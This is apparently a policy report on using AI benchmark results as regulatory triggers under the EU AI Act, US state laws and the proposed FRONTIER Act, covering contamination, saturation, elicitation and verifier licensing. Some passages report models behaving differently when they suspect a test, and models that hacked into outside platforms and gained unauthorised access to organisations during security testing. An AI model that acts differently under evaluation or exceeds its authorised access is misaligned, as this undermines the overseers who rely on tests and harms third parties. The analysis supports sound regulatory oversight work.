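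Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found less cause for concern in an older group of 47 public models. They compared scores on original questions with scores on reworded ones, which a model can't answer from memory of the exact text. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. To check that the method could detect leaks, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the new one, after an adjustment for differences in difficulty.

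So leaks that affect all models about equally leave the ranking intact, while an unusually heavy leak like ERNIE's can overturn it. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so evenly spread leaks would partly cancel out. But even evenly spread leaks can push a model past a fixed 50% threshold. If the 45% model had memorised four of the 40 tasks, its expected score would be 4 plus 45% of the other 36, or 20.2, which is just over half.

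An accidental leak in a trigger test would therefore be more likely to impose duties on models that don't warrant them than to exempt dangerous ones. A specifier would want to correct for the leak either way, but outsiders have trouble doing so. *CleanScore* (2026) points out that most detection methods need the model's internal probabilities, a comparison model known to be clean, or control of the test before publication. Its own method needs only the model's answers, but someone has to write new versions of the questions that keep the same correct answers and reasoning.

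### How long a test stays useful

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation for 60 benchmarks by comparing the highest score with the fifth-highest. It divides the gap by its standard error to get a ratio R, and defines saturation as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, which the paper classes as high.

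By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

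The count of 29, and so the figure of "nearly half", is rough because it depends heavily on one assumption. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that 400 questions counted as 20. This makes the error bars much wider and saturation easier to find. When they used the actual number instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the order from least to most saturated changed little.

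OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, in February 2026. If a law had named it as a trigger, legislators would have had to amend that law about as soon as companies had learned to comply.

A trigger test can still work when the best models score near the maximum, because it only has to separate models near the threshold. It becomes useless once every new model solves 20 of the 40 tasks and triggers the duties. El Filali and Bedar report one benchmark designer's advice that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%, to leave room for improvement. That suits a leaderboard meant to last for years, but a 50% threshold depends on tasks of medium difficulty, which will go out of date sooner.

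### Stating the assumptions

Every conclusion drawn from a test depends on assumptions like these, which developers often leave unstated. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to identify and defend them, with review by third parties. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They focus on the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

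A developer whose model scored 16 on the 40-task suite would have to explain why no attacker could get a higher score from it. Pointing to a budget of a million tokens per task would be a poor answer if the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of their assumptions. They propose that development should halt if the tests show unacceptable danger or if the justification is inadequate.

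Another assumption is that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but some models show signs of recognising tests and behave differently when they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as a threat to validity. In *SayDo* (2026), one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks.

In reply, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that tests may miss abilities but suggests treating each score as a minimum and leaving a safety margin. The margin would be hard to choose. In the UK results, raising the token cap added 12 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on another, so a single margin for all tests would be too small for some and needlessly strict for others.

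Later work has mostly developed the "declare" half of the idea. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context that evaluators should report and justify, including who the auditor was and what resources they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to explain how the results affected their decisions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is closer to the original because its assessors ask which assumptions rule out other explanations of a result. Developers' own policies still fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company ratings of 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0% for evidence that those processes were sufficient.

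### What two honest testers would have to agree on

For two honest testers to reach the same verdict on the same model, the specifier would have to fix at least these points:

- the version of the model, and whether its refusals are switched off
- the version of each task, and how to remove broken or leaked ones
- the tools and agent program
- the token cap, for each attempt and in total
- the number of attempts, any feedback between them, and which answer counts
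- the number of repeat runs, and what to do when the score is within the margin of error

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises settling the threshold at the design stage instead of debating it during the evaluation. The other items on the list should also be settled then, because a company that knows its model solved 19 tasks has a strong incentive to question the twentieth.

Even when most of the list is fixed, testers can reach opposite verdicts if the suite is small and each tester runs it once. Again assuming independent tasks and runs, two testers following identical instructions on the 45% model would disagree about 43% of the time. With five runs each, they would still disagree about 16% of the time.

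Two testers can also agree and both be wrong. If they use the same token cap and it is too low to reveal a model's dangerous capabilities, both will conclude that the model is harmless. One option is to set a minimum protocol, let any tester go beyond it, and count the highest score that others can reproduce as the result. Developers would find results somewhat harder to predict, but the tests would be more likely to catch what an attacker could do.

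The researchers varied caps, the number of attempts and wording, but did not compare tests that different institutions, such as a regulator and a company, wrote for the same model. The results show that a developer could obtain a low score with a protocol that looks reasonable, but not how often developers do so. A public institute could also underestimate a model's capabilities unintentionally, for example because it cannot afford 50 million tokens per task.

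## EU legal texts: the Commission, the Code of Practice and systemic-risk models

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on the most capable general-purpose models, but it contains no capability test. The Parliament and the Council, which adopted the Act in 2024, set a general criterion and one numerical threshold. They empowered the Commission to add benchmarks, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Once a model falls under these duties, its developer chooses most of the tests and decides which results are alarming.

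### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, a model is classed as systemic-risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't specify a tool or a score. An equivalent law for the invented suite of 40 security tasks would cover models with "high" security skills without specifying the tasks, the number of attempts or the 50% figure.

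The next paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission therefore needs no test result to apply the duties to a model above that figure, and the burden of proof falls on a developer who disagrees. The capability criterion still applies to models below the figure, but without the presumption.

Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, all computation used to improve a model before deployment counts toward the threshold, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that other models produce). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage of training. Computation used to answer users doesn't appear to count, even though larger token budgets raised some scores by about 12 points in the UK institute's study.

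Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the thresholds and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". This is a duty, but it applies only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is. According to Recital 111, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. That standard is demanding, given how differently safety benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the study by Desai and colleagues.

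The legal effect of an added benchmark is also unclear. If the Commission adopted the 40-task suite, a score of 20 might create a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, as the compute figure does, or it might only be one piece of evidence for them. Article 51 allows either reading. A delegated act would have to settle the matter, because under a presumption the developer has to prove that its model is an exception.

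### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability criterion "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore begin before training ends. This works for computation, which companies plan months ahead, but it works badly for a capability test.

With its notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. The developer needs evidence about more than one kind of risk, since a score of 12 out of 40 on computer security is no evidence about biological weapons. The Commission would also have to consider whether better elicitation would have produced a higher score.

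If a developer doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model after learning of it. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must give reasons for the alert but doesn't have to test the model first.

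For a designation, the Commission must consider seven criteria, which Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
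- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

The Annex sets a figure only for business reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria, so it's unclear how many solved tasks would make up for a small customer base. Because Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact", the Commission could probably designate a widely used model that is much less capable than the best ones. The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act, so it could add a specific test too.

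### A model just below the compute figure

A hypothetical company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, 5% below the 10^25 threshold. The model solves 24 of the 40 security tasks, about as many as the best models on the market, but is mediocre at most other things.

No presumption applies, so the company has to choose the benchmarks and judge for itself whether the model has high-impact capabilities. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines contain no exhaustive method for determining systemic risk. The company could honestly decide to notify if it looks at the security suite, or that it has nothing to report if it averages scores over many subjects.

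If fine-tuning before release adds 6 × 10^23 operations, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 and the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies. The two-week notification period would start when the company knows the total will pass the threshold, which might be the day it approves the fine-tuning budget.

If the company stays below the figure and doesn't notify, the scientific panel or the Commission has to raise the matter. *Article 91* lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. Whether the company should have notified is a question of compliance, so a request for its test results would be fairly easy to justify.

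A legal basis for testing the model is harder to find. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the class. This model isn't in the class yet, but the Commission could argue that a test would check compliance with the duty to notify. After an alert from the panel, it could instead rely on Article 90, which lets it use its investigative powers to assess the alert. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the powers are four months old and the courts have had little chance to rule on them.

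The Commission would then weigh the 24 solved tasks alongside the other six criteria. If it designated the model, the company would have the same duties as a rival that had used ten times as much computation. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". A large improvement in rival models might be such a reason, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

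### The developer's tests and the Code's risk tiers

Once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, its developer has to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce the systemic risks. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a European standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Until a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. A developer that doesn't follow one must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

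Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice and lets it invite developers to help draft them. As adopted in 2024, the article also let the Commission write common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, so it did not need that fallback.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to set *systemic risk tiers*, levels of danger against which they judge their models. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

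- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Each tier must be measurable, and the developer must define it by what a model can do. The developer may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

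The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risk. The tiers are therefore trigger tests within a compliance duty. The legislature and the Commission determine which developers must have them, but the developer defines the conditions for reaching each tier.

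Two companies could follow these rules and still set very different tests. One might set its first cyber tier at solving 20 of the 40 tasks, with one attempt each, while another might set it at a complete intrusion into a well-defended network. Both tiers are measurable and describe capabilities. A model that solved 24 tasks would need stronger safeguards at the first company but might not need them at the second. The rule about an unreached tier would do little to prevent this, because the first company could satisfy it by adding a tier at 30 tasks.

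The Code limits a developer's choice of protocol more than its choice of tiers. Elicitation has to match what realistic attackers could do, and developers need independent outside evaluators as well as their own, with some exceptions. But the Code doesn't set a token cap or a number of attempts, so the developer still has to decide how many of each a realistic attacker would have.

### The Commission's own evaluations

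The AI Office can run its own evaluations instead of relying on developers' results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the company's employees have. The company must remove technical limits that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". These limits could presumably include refusals, if they prevented testers from measuring a model's hacking skills.

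The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the testers do. This matters for a held-out test because the logs would contain the questions.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation only requires the Commission to take these contracts into account. Treating them as disqualifying would leave few candidates, because many experienced testers work for AI companies. Developers can object to an expert they consider unsuitable.

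The regulation's chapter on evaluations covers access and experts but does not specify the content of the tests. The AI Office or its experts could run all 40 tasks with five attempts each and a budget of 50 million tokens, or run entirely different tests. If the model were not yet classified as posing systemic risk, the result would be evidence for designating it, though no score would require designation. If the model were already classified, the result could show that the developer's own tests had missed something.

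In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has finished investigating. It can do this on a *prima facie* finding (one that looks justified on the initial evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous capability would not be enough without evidence of a breach, such as a failure to notify or an inadequate evaluation.

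### Advice on the missing benchmarks

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six reports on how the Act treats general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. The reports are non-binding advice. The centre's 2025 collection of outside studies includes a proposal to combine existing benchmarks into one compact measure of general capability. This measure would fit Article 51 quite well, because the Commission could adopt it by delegated act and apply it to any model, regardless of its training compute.

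A combined score is harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, but it can obscure a model's strength in one area. The company's model that solved 24 security tasks but had mediocre results elsewhere would probably get a low score. To cover that model, the Commission would still have to use the Annex XIII criteria.

A combined score also needs a rule for models that drop below a rising threshold. If the Commission set the threshold at 90% of the best model's score, and the best model scored 80, the threshold would be 72 and a model scoring 75 would be in the systemic-risk class. If a new model then scored 90, the threshold would rise to 81 and the older model would be below it, although it would be as dangerous as before. The Act provides for reassessment only where the Commission has designated a model individually, so a delegated act would need to specify whether a model that entered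 the class by its score can also leave by it.

Vanschoren's double trigger, also proposed to the centre, would use safety benchmarks as well as capability scores. Under the Act, capability alone puts a model in the systemic-risk class, so good safety results would not automatically keep it out. The Commission could partly adopt Vanschoren's scheme without new legislation by accepting safety benchmarks as evidence when a developer argues that its capable model presents no systemic risks. But current safety benchmarks have weaknesses, so it would be unwise to accept them as sufficient proof.

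### Enforcement since August 2026

The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original compute figure and no named benchmarks. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has promised further guidance on the systemic-risk thresholds, including through delegated acts. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, the Commission's announcement mentioned no delegated act or designation. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protecting trade secrets, but its enforcement pages don't contain one. Without the list, outsiders can't easily tell which developers have notified the Commission and which have decided they don't need to.

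The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His subjects include model testing. According to the Commission, companies that build products on someone else's model can now file complaints if they think its developer has broken the rules, and these complaints can concern the developer's evaluations.

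*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission document, calls private "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues aren't enough. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

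The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. He writes that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and that the Office expected developers to have already checked whether they met the systemic-risk criteria.

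Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It did not ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

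The number of companies is often quoted without separating safety requests from copyright requests. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv connects that figure with the copyright questions, so fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

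The requests followed testing incidents over the summer. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen's questions about theft, monitoring and outside evaluators are reasonable after such incidents. But Euractiv describes no question about how a developer chose its risk tiers, which is the part of the system with the least outside control.

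A request for information is also a mild measure. The Commission describes it as a step before a possible formal investigation, and a company that ignores one gets another request before it risks a fine. False or misleading answers can also lead to fines, so a developer can't safely invent test results, but it can still report accurate results from a weak test.

### Who ends up deciding

The table shows how the work is divided.

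| Decision | Who makes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability criterion | Legislature | Unchanged since 2024 |
| Compute figure | Legislature, with the Commission able to change it | 10^25 operations |
| Capability benchmarks | Commission, by delegated act | None in the consolidated text |
| Whether a model below the compute figure qualifies | Developer, unless the Commission designates the model | No designation announced |
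| Protocol for the developer's tests | Developer, within the Code's minimum requirements | No European standard |
| Risk tiers and acceptable risk | Developer, within the Code's limits | Each company has its own |
| Content of the Commission's own tests | AI Office or its appointed experts | Rules on access and experts in force since July 2026 |

Lawyers call this arrangement *co-regulation*, because a public authority sets the aims and industry helps write the rules for meeting them. Critics object that those rules contain most of the substance. A company that chooses its own tiers largely decides when its own safeguards begin, and the public has no vote on how much risk is accepted. Hadfield and Clark's "democratic deficit" applies more strongly here than to a standards committee, where a company's rivals would at least take part.

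The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and is also responsible for the codes and guidelines that explain them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This adds to the worry, because an office that helped produce the Code may be reluctant to conclude that following it isn't enough.

Defenders can reply that no regulator could have written good tiers in 2025, and that the companies knew more about their models than anyone else. The Code resembles what Schuett and colleagues recommended, which was to require developers to have a policy but let them work out the details under supervision. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, because only a harmonised standard gives a developer a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can therefore accept the Code as a method and still reject a company's tiers as too lax, ask for the evidence or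 run its own tests on the model.

The Commission can also make the Code's vague parts more specific without renegotiating them. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, does this for the commitment that requires developers to divide responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance among their staff. The study interprets the commitment with the methods lawyers use for statutes and turns it into a checklist. A similar study could spell out what counts as an appropriate cyber tier, though developers would be freer to ignore it than a delegated act.

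The reply works better as a defence of the Act's design than of its present operation. The AI Office has the legal power to correct a bad tier, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office also has no published benchmark for comparing companies' tiers. If one developer requires safeguards at 20 tasks and another at 30, the Commission can ask both to justify their choice, but it would need its own view of the right number to tell the second that 30 is too high.

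## US legal texts: numbers in statutes and tests left to developers or licensed verifiers

The European Commission has the power to write a capability test, but the US states that regulate the most capable models haven't given any official a comparable power. California, New York and Illinois use training compute and revenue to decide which companies their laws cover, and each covered company then writes the capability thresholds for its own safeguards. Several bills in Congress would add private verifiers or government testers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

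### The state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify any tasks, protocol or score.

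Suppose a company uses the invented suite of 40 computer-security tasks and promises extra security for any model that solves 20. If it then releases a model that solves 24 but doesn't add the security, it has broken its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival with a threshold of 38 could release an identical model without breaking any promise. The attorney general can also act against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but can't reject a threshold for being too high. A company that makes a strict promise therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that makes a weak one. It can loosen the promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

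California's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally included a $100 million floor on training cost and covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute figure. Dropping distilled models could matter, because they can inherit much of a larger model's ability for a fraction of the cost. A distilled model might solve 24 of the 40 tasks after far fewer than 10^26 operations.

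### How a placeholder became the definition

No US statute on frontier models appears to use a capability test to decide which models or developers it covers. The closest federal text was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that could seriously endanger security, including helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control.

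Under the order, a model qualified even if its safeguards blocked the dangerous abilities. The order didn't specify the tasks or what level of performance counted as "high". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order directed the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duties, and used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the department did so. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the placeholder was 10^23.

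The larger figure was meant to apply only until a regulator wrote something better, but it outlasted the order and is now the definition in three states. Maldonado argues that it has no strong technical basis and points out that no model on the market had reached it in 2023.

California's legislature dropped the capability clause from SB 1047 after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. Under the final version, which was vetoed, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. The agency couldn't have replaced compute with another measure or changed the $100 million cost floor, which was fixed in the statute.

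*Legal Considerations* suggests that a statute describe the relevant capabilities in general terms and that an agency write the specific criteria. An agency's definition is easier to update but more open to legal challenge. The state legislatures have instead relied on compute. Their laws have no second, capability-based trigger for finished models, and the need for a figure that companies can calculate before training doesn't explain why.

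### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
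| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

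The text dated the day before introduction prints the compute figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The sponsors clearly meant 10^26.

Because of its spending condition, the bill covers different companies from California's law. A company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years would have to publish a framework under the bill but would not be subject to California's strictest rules. A company with the same spending and almost no revenue would not be subject to either.

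The framework must describe the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer has to translate that definition into test scores. Nobody knows how many of the 40 tasks a model must solve before it could contribute to $1 billion in damage, so a cautious company might set its threshold at 15 tasks while a less cautious one chooses 35.

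A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could narrow that range. Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, this official would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks through notice and comment, the public procedure for adopting federal rules, and then review them every year. The requirements would have to address risk thresholds, so the Under Secretary might require every cyber test to allow at least five attempts per task. The deadline is ambitious, since *Legal Considerations* reports that notice and comment takes several months to several years.

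A company could argue that the minimum requirements govern what a framework must explain, not where it must set its thresholds. It might also have a defence against a fine, because the bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violating its section on frameworks, and that section doesn't mention the Under Secretary's requirements. Congress could fix this in one sentence, and would need to if it wants the regulator to be able to correct weak tests.

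### Coverage figures that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose figures that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute figure, but the Under Secretary could only raise it or leave it unchanged.

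Raising the figure solves the problem of too many models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The bill would not cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations that solves 30 of the 40 tasks, so its developer would need no report, framework or verification for it. The Commerce Department could use the bill's emergency powers against the model only if it was derived from one already under an emergency order. In the EU, the Commission could designate the same model without a change in the law.

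### How verifiers would write and lose their tests

An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit a plan with its proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" and explain how these will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks.

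The verifier judges whether a very large developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A test score can't determine whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Two verifiers might agree that a model solves 30 of the 40 tasks and still reach opposite conclusions, because only one thinks its value for medical research justifies the danger. Hadfield and Clark's worry about private bodies making political choices applies here, although Congress would have chosen the principle the verifiers apply.

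Each developer hires its own verifier, so a developer could look for one whose tests are easy to pass. To guard against this, the bill has the Under Secretary set conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a token budget or a number of attempts. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. That would be valuable because two honest testers can easily disagree if each runs a small suite only once.

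The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. Methods commonly become obsolete, as when OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. Revocation would be a blunt remedy for a good verifier that relied on such a benchmark and mainly needed a new test. The plan for keeping methods current is presumably meant to prevent this, but a verifier that had fallen behind would depend on the Under Secretary accepting an update as enough.

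A verifier can also lose its licence if models it assessed turn out to have inadequate precautions. It can keep the licence by showing that it spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. Losing the licence is the main threat verifiers face, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

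The bill is more lenient toward the developer. When a verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can be fined for withholding access or failing to submit a report, but the bill's list of punishable violations doesn't include ignoring the recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, which may partly close this gap.

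### An optional government test for emergencies

The bill leaves room for one government-written trigger test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the Secretary has published methods relevant to that finding, the department must first apply them to the developer's activities and write a technical assessment. The department could publish the 40-task suite as one of these methods. A score of 24 would then be evidence for an order, but the Secretary would still have to show that the danger was present or impending.

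The Secretary does not have to publish any methods. Not publishing them leaves the Secretary with one less step to complete, and gives developers less idea of what might lead to an order. The Secretary can also issue a provisional order before any technical assessment, but it lasts 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Violating either kind can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

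These would be the only powers the government, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

One worry is that the rules would burden companies whose models are harmless, which Maldonado calls a "compliance tax" in criticizing compute thresholds generally. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin answers that the bill affects only a handful of companies because it ties coverage to large research spending. That is true of the requirements for frameworks and verifiers, but the bottom tier has no spending condition. A small company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

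Opponents of the bill's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, objected more to its proposed three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. A safety group told reporters that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

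The July bill has no three-year limit, but it would block new state obligations on developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Disclosure includes the benchmarks and thresholds used in testing, so California couldn't require developers to publish their scores on a state-written test suite. The sponsors say developers need one national standard instead of fifty. That argument is stronger when the national standard contains a test, because developers would otherwise have to run many versions of it, but the FRONTIER Act would block state tests without supplying a federal one.

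Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and campaigns for it, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Like Hadfield and Clark, Fathom relies on competition to improve the methods and on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. That threat works slowly if bad work comes to light only through a catastrophe. Fathom also asks for more powers to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

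Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill was imperfect but could pass. By late August he wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform during testing (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### The bill's status and its rivals

H.R. 9925 has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a record from early September, lists its referral to two House committees on the day of introduction and no later action. Subramanyam had hoped for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 other bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse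 and have to be reintroduced.

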